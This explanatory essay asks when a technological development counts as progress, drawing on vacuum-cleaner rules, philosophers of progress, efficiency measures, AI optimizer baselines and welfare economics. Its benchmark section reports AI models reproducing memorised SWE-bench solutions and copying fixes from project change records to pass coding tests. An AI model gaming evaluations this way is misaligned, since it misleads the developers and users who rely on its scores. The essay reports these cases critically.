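# How to judge whether a technological development counts as progress

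## Development, improvement and progress

In everyday speech, technological progress means the arrival of newer or more powerful tools. Philosophers and historians use the word "progress" more strictly, to mean a change for the better. A more powerful tool that leaves nobody better off is progress only in the everyday sense. Judging whether a technological development counts as progress requires knowing what people want the technology for, who gains and who loses by it, and what they would have had without it. Thinkers have argued over such judgements since the eighteenth century, and governments, companies and researchers rely partly on them when deciding which technologies to fund, restrict or postpone.

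### More watts, same dust

Household vacuum cleaners show that a more powerful motor does not necessarily clean better. European shoppers used to choose a cleaner by its wattage (the rate at which the motor draws electricity), assuming that more power meant cleaner carpets, and manufacturers encouraged them with ever stronger motors. According to the European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners*, average power rose from 1,200 watts in 1990 to about 1,800 around 2010. Germany's Federal Environment Agency, in *same performance at less cost*, called advertising based on wattage misleading because wattage does not indicate suction. The German broadcaster DW reported that poor aerodynamics in the tube and nozzle often wasted the motor's output.

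The European Union then limited vacuum cleaner motors to 1,600 watts from 2014 and 900 watts from 2017. *New vacuum cleaners* (2017), a notice from the European consumers' federation BEUC, reports that in tests by its British member Which?, machines launched since 2014 still removed dust to a high standard while using significantly less energy.

Those tests show that good cleaning never needed the extra watts. They don't compare a 2010 cleaner with a 1990 one, and the low-power models work well partly because of better nozzles and motors. A simpler case is a household that replaces a 1,200-watt cleaner with an 1,800-watt one that picks up the same amount of dust. The new device uses 50% more power, but all the household gets from the change is a larger electricity bill.

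A *development* is any new or altered technology or method that people can use, whether or not it makes anything better. An *improvement* is a development that makes something better for stated people, by a stated standard and against a stated baseline. The *baseline* is what one compares the development with, such as the past or the best available alternative. The stronger, 1,800-watt cleaner is a development, but it is not an improvement for the household when the standard is dust removed and the baseline is its old machine. It may well have been an improvement for a manufacturer whose standard is sales.

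The choice of baseline can change the size of an improvement as much as any engineering does. The Commission puts the yearly consumption of a newly sold cleaner, used 50 hours a year, at 65 kilowatt-hours in 1990 and 35 in 2020, a saving of 30. But it also estimates that the 2020 figure would have been 105 without the rules, which makes the saving 70. Neither number is wrong, but the larger one depends on a model of what manufacturers would have done, which someone could dispute even if they accepted all the meter readings.

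A development counts as *progress* overall if its improvements outweigh its harms by the standard used, and as *regress* if it leaves things worse by that standard. The low-power vacuum cleaner is an easy case because it uses less electricity, cleans as well, and under the 2017 rules may make no more than 80 decibels of noise, where Which? had measured some machines at 90. Most developments improve one thing and damage another, so someone has to judge whether the improvements outweigh the harms.

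### Along what path, by what standard

The Roots of Progress essay *What is progress?*, by the organisation's founder, Jason Crawford, defines progress at its most basic as advancement along a path, or towards a state that counts as more advanced by some standard. It gives the example of a doctor who speaks of the progress of a disease, meaning only that the disease has moved further along its course. The word has no meaning without a path or a standard.

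Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) treats "change" and "development" as neutral descriptions and "progress" as a normative term: a step from stage A to stage B is progress only if B is better than A by some criterion. The entry applies this to scientific publications. A paper that moved its field in the wrong direction contributed no progress, however novel or widely cited it was.

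We can measure progress by the distance from a starting point or by the distance left to a goal. A pianist who wants to keep improving compares this year's playing with last year's, and needs no picture of a perfect pianist. A traveller to San Francisco has to count the distance still to go. The two measures are sure to agree only when there is a single route from the start to the goal. Vacuum cleaner engineers who counted watts were measuring how far they had come from the motors of 1990, which did not show how much closer they were to a clean floor.

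In the same entry's terms, watts were an indicator, a measure that helps people estimate whether they have made progress but is not itself the goal. The entry also distinguishes whether a step is progressive from whether it seems progressive on the available evidence. A development may be progress before anyone knows it, and an indicator may keep rising for twenty years after it has stopped tracking the goal.

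The standard for progress can also change while the technology stays the same. *Progress toward what?*, a post on the Progress Forum, a discussion site for people who study progress, gives the Apollo moon landings as its example. The programme looked like progress to people who pictured the moon as a future American suburb, but many now call it a waste. Daniel Sarewitz, who writes on science policy, says that people always act in the expectation of progress towards some goal, and that the goals are themselves in dispute. In *The Idea of Progress*, Sarewitz sorts these goals into truth, ideals such as justice or piety, and concrete outcomes that people can specify in advance. Every judgement of progress therefore assumes some goal, though how to judge when people hold rival final goals is a separate problem.

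### Capabilities, outcomes and growth

Crawford's most useful distinction is between two things that "progress" commonly covers at once. *Progress in capabilities* is an increase in what people are able to do, whatever they use it for. In The Roots of Progress essay it takes in better scientific theories, inventions that work more powerfully, reliably or efficiently, greater production and wealth, and better-organised institutions. *Progress in outcomes* is an increase in what people finally value. For a humanist like Crawford that is human well-being, in which he includes health and happiness but also knowledge, beauty, love, adventure and purpose. (The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use "capability" in a richer sense, for a person's ability to live a life that he or she has reason to value. That sits closer to Crawford's outcomes.)

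The 1,800-watt cleaner was not progress in capabilities, because its owner could do nothing new with it. A cleaner that lifted more dust in less time would have been. The outcome would then depend on whether the owner spent the spare half hour with friends or cleaned twice as often because the neighbours did, which no test of the machine can show.

Crawford uses "growth" to mean an increase in population, the economy and the scale of human activity, without implying that the increase is good. By the Commission's count, the number of vacuum cleaners in use in the 27 countries of today's EU rose from 121 million in 1990 to 271 million in 2020. Supporters and opponents of growth can agree on these figures, but they can't agree in the same way on whether the increase is progress, because calling it progress means approving of it. Crawford says that people either believe in progress or deny it,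 while many people accept that growth is real and campaign against it.

Crawford uses the word "progress" for both capabilities and outcomes because he thinks they support each other. He holds that progress in capabilities generally leads to progress in outcomes, and that although the different kinds of progress do not always advance together, each depends on the others over the long term. In his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he calls science, technology and industry good "not in themselves, but because they ultimately promote human well-being".

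The words "on the whole" and "ultimately" limit the claim to technology as a whole over the long run. It can be true even if many gadgets are useless and some developments are disastrous. Someone convinced that two centuries of machinery made people healthier has learned that developments are good on average, but still has to examine each new one. The claim is also hard to test, since its defenders can treat any divergence between power and well-being as temporary. Crawford doesn't treat it as a guarantee. He writes that progress needs steering, that it always creates new problems, and that technology inside an evil social system can do more harm than good.

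### The quarrel over the idea

The opposing view dates back at least to 1750, when the Academy of Dijon gave its prize to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*. The Academy had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had purified morals, and Rousseau answered that it had corrupted them. He argues that refined manners teach everyone to behave alike, so nobody can tell a true friend from a false one until a crisis comes, when it is too late. Trust and real esteem then disappear. He describes Egypt, Greece, Rome, Constantinople and China as learned societies that were depraved or conquered, and contrasts them with the simple virtue of the early Persians, the Scythians and Sparta.

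Rousseau's mechanism deserves more respect than his list of cases. He chose the cases himself, took military defeat as a sign of moral decay, and assumed that learning caused whatever followed it. He is worth reading on this question because he concedes that the sciences and arts had advanced "towards perfection". In Crawford's terms, he accepts that there was progress in capabilities but denies that there was progress in outcomes.

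The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician writing during the Terror of the French Revolution, argued the opposite with equal confidence. His *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published posthumously in 1795, sets out three hopes: an end to inequality between nations, growing equality within each of them, and the real betterment of humankind. He reasoned that if constant natural laws let people predict eclipses, the record of human history should also support forecasts, provided the forecaster claims no more certainty than the observations allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he held that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other, and that a setback can form part of a longer improvement. He thought progress might change speed but would not reverse while the earth kept its place in the universe and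 humanity kept its faculties and resources.

Condorcet himself saw that this last condition might be hard to meet, and asked whether rising prosperity, by increasing the population, might eventually lead to "degeneracy and destruction". His standard is also open to objection because it measured other peoples by their distance from the French and the Anglo-Americans, and he spoke of African "barbarism". Postcolonial critics have since argued that ideals that treat Europe as the standard helped to justify empire.

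Two world wars and the rise of totalitarian states refuted, in Crawford's view, Condorcet's beliefs that progress is inevitable and that morals always improve along with material conditions. Many philosophers who still defend the idea of progress now describe it as possible but not certain, local, uneven and without a fixed end point. This narrower view helps anyone judging a technology, because they have to assess the particular case rather than appeal to the general course of history.

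The American historian Leo Marx raised this doubt in the title of his 1987 essay, *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* His diagnosis concerns the relation between means and ends. *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (The Frailest Thing, 2011) quotes a passage from another of his essays about an early republican formula for progress. Under that formula, people direct improved technical means to the ends of society. He argues that a technocratic commitment replaced it during the nineteenth century, and better technology became "the basis and the measure" of progress. People kept improving the means and stopped asking what they were for, without having to decide to abandon the ends.

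Supporters of technology have given a similar account. Freethink's *How technocracy made us doubt progress* blames this doubt on too much enthusiasm for "scientific management", the ordering of work by technical experts. In 1911 its champion, Frederick Taylor, wanted to extend it from the factory to churches, charities and universities. The article defends the idea of progress, while Marx questions it, so their agreement about where the trouble started is some evidence that they are right.

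### Good by definition, or an open question

This quarrel is partly about facts and partly about what "progress" means. Crawford makes progress good by definition. He writes that if something called progress destroys human well-being, it "hardly deserves the name". By progress in the sciences, Rousseau means only that they advanced, and he leaves open whether the advance did anyone good.

If progress is good by definition, nobody can be against it, but nobody can tell whether a machine counts as progress just by looking at it. The danger is that an argument can switch between two meanings of the word unnoticed, as in "a new engine is technological progress, progress is good, therefore the engine is good." The first step uses "progress" to mean more power and the second uses it to mean a better life, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

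If calling something progress leaves open whether it is good, one can say that a more reliable nerve gas is both progress in chemistry and a calamity. But this usage also allows the phrase "bad progress", which most readers hear as a contradiction. Writers then use scare quotes, as an American court did in 1971 when it described environmental law as a check on the "destructive engine of material 'progress'". Because "progress" no longer implies approval, writers need another word to say whether a development is good.

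A commenter on the Progress Forum post *Progress toward what?* says that progress studies generally presupposes that industrial, scientific and economic development is good, and would rather leave the rest to philosophers. The original poster responds with the examples of nuclear energy, plastic and thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. People used all three widely, but they differ greatly in whether they were worth the risk, and a field that assumes development is good has no way to distinguish between them on that basis.

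It is possible to get most of the benefit of both choices by dividing the labour among the words. "Development" then covers thalidomide as readily as a vaccine. "Progress in capabilities" records a gain in power and approves of nothing. "Progress" on its own is the verdict, and a judge reaches it last, after asking in this order:

1. What exactly is the development, and with what baseline should one compare it?
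2. Does it work better than that baseline at the job people want done?
3. Do people's lives go better because of it, and whose?
4. Did anything improve at all, or did people only change what they do?
5. If people disagree about the goal, does the verdict survive a change of goal?
6. If the development is progress, is it better to have it sooner?
7. Does it raise or lower the risk of disaster, and what ought to arrive before it?
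8. Who is entitled to decide?

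## Test whether the new thing works better

The narrowest test of a development is whether it does a particular job better than the thing it would replace. A household can find out which of two vacuum cleaners picks up more dust without first deciding what makes a good life. Some philosophers have therefore hoped that this part of the judgement could be objective.

### Better at its intended function

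In *Remarks on technological progress*, the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto (1984) argues that technology and science have different aims, so technology advances when new tools perform their intended function more effectively, while science advances when new theories add to what people know. He was following Henryk Skolimowski. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports Skolimowski's view that science is concerned with what is and technology with what is to be.

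Niiniluoto thinks people can speak unambiguously of progress in tractors, locomotives or computers if they agree on what they want from the machine and how much each thing matters. When two groups give different weight to something, such as harm to nature or society, he concludes that their evaluations become "incommensurable" (quoted in the philosopher Miguel Ángel Quintanilla's *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, 1998). The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it for rival scientific frameworks that lack a common measure.

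In 1412, Cologne's city council permanently banned a wheel for spinning silk thread that Walter Kesenger had offered to build. The council decided that the wheel would ruin many people in the city who spun silk for a living, according to its declaration, quoted in *A New Interpretation of Technological Progress* (Gorokhov, 1998). It did not dispute that the wheel would work. If Kesenger cared about thread per day and the council about livelihoods, no measurement of the wheel could have settled their disagreement.

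"Incommensurable" may be too strong a word, though. Kesenger and the council could have agreed on how much thread the wheel would produce and roughly how many spinners it would put out of work. They could also have agreed that, of two equally fast wheels, the one that put nobody out of work was better. Their verdicts conflict only when more thread means fewer jobs, though admittedly most of the hard cases are like this.

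### Objectives, results and two ratios

Quintanilla wanted a measure that would not depend on anyone's interests. He starts from a *technical system*, which is a device together with its materials and its user. For a washing machine, the system includes the dirty clothes, water, soap, electricity and the person who chooses the programme. Every system has a set of objectives, O, the states of affairs people want it to produce, and a set of results, R, the states of affairs it does produce. One user may care most about saving water and another about white shirts, but Quintanilla holds that they can still agree on what the machine was supposed to do and what it did.

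From these two sets he builds two ratios:

effectiveness = |O ∩ R| / |O|

efficiency = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

The bars stand for the size of a set. O ∩ R contains the objectives the system achieved, and O ∪ R contains everything that people wanted or got. Effectiveness is the share of the objectives that the system achieves. Efficiency is lower whenever the system also produces things that nobody asked for. *Problemas conceptuales y políticas de desarrollo tecnológico* (Quintanilla, 1990) describes efficiency as the objectives achieved in proportion to the logical sum of those intended and all the results obtained.

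He did not use the engineers' definition of efficiency, useful work divided by energy consumed, because many technologies have aims that have nothing to do with energy. He also avoided the economists' definition, the value of the results divided by their cost, because it makes a washing machine less efficient whenever the price of soap goes up. His own ratio agrees with the engineers' when useful work is the only objective. If a motor turns 100 joules of electricity into 40 joules of useful work and 60 of waste heat, its efficiency is then 40/100 on either definition.

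Suppose a household wants a washing machine to remove stains, rinse out the soap, spin the clothes nearly dry and finish within an hour. Machine A does all of this except the spinning, and it hums. Machine B does all four but also loosens buttons, fades colours, shrinks wool, shakes the floor, drowns out conversation and wakes the neighbours.

| | Aims met, out of 4 | Unwanted results | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
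|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Machine B | 4 | 6 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The denominator of A's efficiency is 5, counting the four aims plus the hum, and B's is 10, counting the four aims plus six kinds of damage and noise. B is more effective and A is more efficient, so which one "works better" depends on the measure. Quintanilla's examples of high effectiveness with low efficiency are killing flies with sledgehammers and, more seriously, fighting plagues with DDT and winning wars with atomic bombs. In the 1990 paper he adds reliability, which measures how well a technique's efficiency lasts over time. A machine whose efficiency drops from 0.60 in the showroom to 0.30 after a year of use does not pass the test for a household that wants to keep it.

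### How free of values the measure is

Quintanilla says one could interpret efficiency, defined this way, as an objective and "value free" measure, although one that depends on the local context. This is right in the sense that anyone who counts from the same lists of aims and results for the two washing machines will get 0.60 and 0.40, whatever they think of washing machines, but somebody first has to decide what to list.

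The scores depend on the list of aims. A household with a clothes line may not care about spinning. If it removes that aim, both machines meet all three remaining aims, but A's efficiency rises to 3/4, or 0.75, while B's falls to 3/10, or 0.30. B's score falls because spinning now counts as an unintended result, like the shrunken wool. Awkwardly, the formula lowers the score for any unintended result, even a welcome one. If a drug turned out to cure a second disease, its efficiency would fall until somebody added that cure to its objectives.

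People do revise objectives in this way. *Diseño y evaluación de tecnologías* (2023), a chapter in Quintanilla's book *Tecnología: un enfoque filosófico*, defines designing as conceiving a system of actions that will efficiently achieve an objective "considered valuable" (translated from Spanish). It adds that objectives may change during the work as designers discover new possibilities. Changing them is sensible engineering, but it lets a designer raise a machine's effectiveness by quietly dropping the aim it fails to meet. Alexander (2009), in a handbook chapter on efficiency, observes that engineers may value efficiency only because a specification requires it. In that case, whoever wrote the specification has already decided what matters.

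The list of results is just as open to choice, and this problem is harder to fix. Machine B's six faults could be counted as two, "damages clothes" and "disturbs the house". With two unwanted results, its efficiency is 4/6, or 0.67, which puts it ahead of machine A without any change to either machine. Weighting the results by importance instead of counting them would bring back the problem that the formula was supposed to remove, because Niiniluoto's two groups disagree about the weights. Quintanilla assumes that people can define and measure both sets independently of anyone's interests, and he does not say how to decide where one result ends and the next begins.

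Near the end of the 1998 article, Quintanilla concedes that a theory of technological progress cannot avoid questions of value, because choosing the objectives is part of defining a technical system. The 1990 paper draws the boundary differently, between internal and external evaluation. Internal evaluation covers a technique's own properties, including feasibility, effectiveness, efficiency and reliability. External evaluation covers its suitability for a group's ends, its risks and its effects on the environment and society. Quintanilla says there are no objective criteria for social effects, only what the members of a society decide by rational and democratic means.

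We can still claim that machine A is more efficient than machine B, but only given these aims and this way of dividing up the results. That conditional claim is useful because two people who disagree about the machines can go through the lists together and find the entry they disagree on, which they couldn't do by arguing about whether machine B was "better".

### Efficiency and innovation

If efficiency were the only measure, a century spent perfecting the washboard would count as progress. This measure would also undervalue new kinds of technology. The first aeroplanes carried few people, unreliably and at great risk, and a well-run railway would have been more efficient.

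Quintanilla therefore adds innovation as a second dimension, by analogy with science. "It will either rain tomorrow or not" is certainly true but uninformative, so philosophers who measure scientific progress consider how informative a theory is as well as whether it is true. He argues that technology likewise progresses both by doing existing jobs more efficiently and by extending human control to parts of reality that no technique had reached. He mainly means radical innovations, which usually create a new type of product. He suggests measuring innovation by the distance between the existing state of things and the state the new system is meant to bring about.

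Adding innovation solves the washboard problem but creates others. Quintanilla proposes combining efficiency and innovation in a single function but does not supply one, so there is no rule for how much efficiency to give up for innovation. Under his innovation principle, technology should extend to "ever more kinds and parts of reality", whether or not anyone has a good use for the added power. Like efficiency, innovation belongs to what Crawford calls progress in capabilities.

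### When the old thing never had a fair chance

Even when everyone agrees on the aims and the way of counting, a comparison between a new technology and an old one can mislead if the old one performed below its best. There is a well-documented example in AI research.

Developers train a large language model by feeding it text and repeatedly adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next. The *optimizer* is the rule that determines each adjustment. Most developers have long used an optimizer named AdamW for *pretraining*, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. Pretraining took over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, so a faster optimizer could save a lot of money. Many researchers have announced new optimizers, typically claiming that they are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Yet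 few developers of large models had switched by 2025, which is odd if the claims are right.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that AdamW, the older optimizer used as the baseline, had been poorly tuned. Every optimizer has *hyperparameters*, settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each adjustment. Inventors of a new optimizer have more reason to tune its settings carefully than to tune AdamW's. The team took a set of AdamW settings that several earlier papers had borrowed from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate. On a model with 100 million parameters, this made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

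They then compared AdamW with ten rivals on equal terms, using models of about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimizer they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this in six combinations of model size and data.
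2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale, and retuned only those in six further combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the twelve sets of results and used it to predict good settings for the largest model. A full search for AdamW at that size found settings only marginally better than the predicted ones.

To express the results as speed-ups, the team fitted a curve to AdamW's error for each model size, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β, where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and α, B and β are constants estimated from the runs. They could then work out how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's error. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to match the error another optimizer reached with 10 billion, that optimizer's speed-up was 1.3.

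No rival optimizer gave a speed-up of more than 1.4 times over the well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, which transform whole matrices of adjustments together while AdamW rescales each number separately, gave a speed-up of about 1.3 times on models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up fell to about 1.1 times and no longer made the models more capable. On a set of standard language tasks, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% and the model trained with Muon, a leading rival, averaged 66.98%. These optimizers can also need up to 10% more computation at each step, which would cancel nearly all of the saving from a 1.1-times speed-up.

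Wen and colleagues found two other ways to get the comparison wrong. One is to give every optimizer the same settings. Lion, a rival to AdamW, works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps the parameters small) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. The other is to compare optimizers before training ends, since their error curves can cross late in training and reverse the ranking. One earlier team had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly but still overstated its own optimizer's advantage, apparently because its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which changed the best learning rate for AdamW.

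The study shows that weak baselines inflated many of the claims, but new optimizers may still be useful. Its largest model was small by commercial standards, and the advantage of the best rivals grew with the amount of data even as it shrank with model size. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, chose a variant of Muon. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently, which Wen's team attributes largely to that benchmark's use of smaller batches of text at each step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such disputes are hard to settle. Researchers have no theory for choosing the right hyperparameters in advance, so they can rarely be sure whether a result reflects the algorithm or the settings. An equally tuned baseline is much better than an untuned one, but nobody can prove that it has been tuned enough.

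### When the yardstick is faulty

A fair baseline does not help if the measure is wrong. AI developers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare their models. As Nguyen says, a benchmark is a proxy for real-world performance, and it works only if the models have not trained on its contents and have learned the skill it is supposed to test. Image classifiers, for example, have recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

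SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer repaired it, and has to write its own repair. Hidden tests check that the fault has gone and that everything else still works. In Quintanilla's terms, they check for the intended result and for some of the unwanted ones.

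By early 2026 the best score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

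- In 35.5% the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8% the tests checked for things that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

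The auditors chose problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A programmer who failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had little room left to show improvement.

Flawed tests make models look worse than they are, but the audit also found a problem that makes them look better. The benchmark's problems and solutions had been on the public internet, where developers collect training text. OpenAI had one model question three others, its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, and Gemini did so given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost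 impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on release notes that mentioned a requirement the problem hadn't stated. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the score.

The company had an interest because it sells the models under test, but outside evidence supports its doubts. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors. In February 2026 the institute gave models better software tools, a better working environment and a larger allowance of text, and their scores rose significantly. Quintanilla's insistence on judging the whole technical system is useful here, because a model's score depends partly on the setup around it.

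OpenAI recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, put the figure at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. A commenter in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had checked the whole set and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This lower figure appears to leave out a fault that OpenAI counted, tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass.

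If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed what the tests wanted, benefited from lax tests, or found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI deletes those records before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

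The broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because the same ones were in the benchmark at both scores. But each of them can turn a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure, and later models may have been better at exploiting them, so we cannot tell from the scores how much AI programming really improved.

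## Test whether people's lives go better

A machine can do its job better without improving anyone's life. Testing whether it has improved lives means deciding what counts as a better life, whose lives to count, what to compare them with, and how long to wait before comparing.

### What counts as a better life

Suppose a taxi driver buys a satellite navigation unit. She finds unfamiliar addresses faster and accepts fares to parts of town she used to avoid. Six months later, her mood is no better, and she has begun to forget the back streets she knew by heart. Whether her life has improved depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers give four main answers.

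*Hedonists* think a life goes better only if it contains more happiness or less suffering, so they would say the unit made no difference. On the *preference* theory, her life goes better when she gets what she wants, and she wanted the unit enough to pay for it. Economists mostly use this theory because they can infer preferences from what people buy. Supporters of an *objective list* think that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. They would have to weigh the streets she has forgotten against whatever she does with the time she saves. Amartya Sen looks at her capabilities, in his richer sense of the word, and these have grown because she can now work anywhere in town.

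Each answer has a known weakness. People get used to bad conditions, so a happiness survey can make a long illness or a life of servitude look tolerable. Preferences can be based on ignorance. Someone has to choose what goes on an objective list and defend it to people who would have chosen differently. Capabilities are hard to measure, because finding out what people could have done is harder than recording what they did. Sen points out that a rich person who fasts and a poor person who starves may eat equally little, but only the rich one could have eaten.

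A judge does not always have to choose among the four theories. A vaccine that saves a child's life, for example, passes under all of them. It makes sense to apply each theory to the development first, and to argue about the theories only if the results differ.

### Whose lives, compared with what, and for how long

The buyers of a new product are easy to count from sales figures, but the product may also affect the workers who make it, the neighbours who breathe its fumes and people not yet born. Some people judge technology by more than its effects on humans. The biologist David Graber, quoted in The Roots of Progress, considered human happiness less important than a wild and healthy planet.

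The fairest baseline for judging a development is usually the best available alternative, though this is also the baseline that sellers have most reason to leave out. If we compare people's lives with how they were in the past, we credit the development with everything else that changed in the meantime. We could instead imagine a world that had gone without it, but then we assume that nobody would have found another solution.

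Some harms take decades to appear, and so do some benefits, such as those of schooling. Waiting for all of them means judging a development too late for the judgment to matter. Anyone who judges earlier should treat the conclusion as provisional and keep collecting evidence that could overturn it.

### When some people gain and others lose

A rich landowner, a shopkeeper and a poor labourer live in an imaginary village. The table shows how many pounds a year each would gain or lose from three developments, compared with carrying on as before.

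| Development | Landowner | Shopkeeper | Labourer | Pareto | Kaldor-Hicks | Priority for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better seed drill | +300 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harvesting machine | +600 | +100 | −300 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Clean well, paid for by a local tax | −300 | −50 | +200 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A development passes the *Pareto test*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if somebody gains and nobody loses. Only the seed drill passes. It is hard to dispute the test when a development passes, but the test gives every loser a veto. Cologne's silk spinners could have used it against Walter Kesenger's wheel, and few important inventions since then would have passed.

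Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A development passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. When gains and losses are measured in money, it passes if they add up to more than zero. The harvesting machine passes with 600 + 100 − 300 = +£400, and the well fails with −£150. The winners don't actually have to pay, though. If the landowner gave the labourer £300, the machine would pass the Pareto test too, but it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if he keeps the money and the labourer is left £300 poorer. Adding pounds also assumes that a pound is worth as much to the landowner as to the labourer.

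*Priority for the worst off* drops that assumption by giving more weight to gains and losses the poorer the person is. With weights of 1 for the landowner, 2 for the shopkeeper and 4 for the labourer, the harvesting machine scores 600 + 200 − 1,200 = −400, and the well scores −300 − 100 + 800 = +400. A stricter version counts only effects on the worst-off person, which would make the seed drill neutral. The weights are hard to justify. With the other two weights unchanged, the machine fails only if the labourer's weight is above about 2.7, so someone who thinks 2 is high enough will call it progress.

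### The price of light

All these tests need figures for what people gain. Prices and output statistics are the easiest to get, but they can be very wrong when the quality of a product changes.

In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) measured how wrong a traditional price index can be. Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, which makes prices hard to compare over two centuries. Nordhaus therefore chose light, because candles and bulbs provide the same service and differ only in how much of it they give. He estimated how efficiently lamps had turned fuel into light since Babylonian times, used this to calculate what people had paid for the light itself, and compared the result with a traditional price index.

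The price of a product can rise while the price of what people use it for falls. Suppose lamp oil doubles in price, but a new lamp gets ten times as much light from each litre. A price index that tracks oil would double even though the price of light had fallen to a fifth of what it was, so the index would overstate the price of light by a factor of ten.

Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes overstate the growth in the price of light since the beginning of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The error averages nearly 4% a year through 1992. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they understated the growth in the output of light by the same factor.

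The calculation can use hours of work instead of money. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) republishes Nordhaus's estimates of how long a person had to work for a fixed amount of light, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. The series runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992, so we can compare an American with people who had no money.

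Nordhaus thought that growth in real wages and overall output might also have been significantly understated. That is plausible, but lighting is an extreme case and doesn't justify assuming a thousandfold error for bread or haircuts. Cheap light is also progress in capabilities, and it doesn't show how people used the light.

Even with better price indexes, output statistics would have two other gaps. They record what people pay for something, which may be far less than it is worth to them. If someone would pay £500 a year for light but gets it for £5, only £5 counts towards output. The statistics also leave out harm to people outside the sale, so they can overstate a development's benefits as easily as understate them.

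### Does more make people happier?

Correcting the prices may show that people are much richer than the statistics suggested. Critics of progress reply that the extra wealth doesn't make people happier, because they soon get used to what they have. The Roots of Progress lists this objection, called the *hedonic treadmill*, among the standard ones.

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin published the best-known evidence for this objection. He found that within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people. But in the United States average happiness had not risen since the 1940s, although average income had grown a great deal. Easterlin argued that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If he is right, a pay rise makes a person happier, but not if everyone else gets the same rise.

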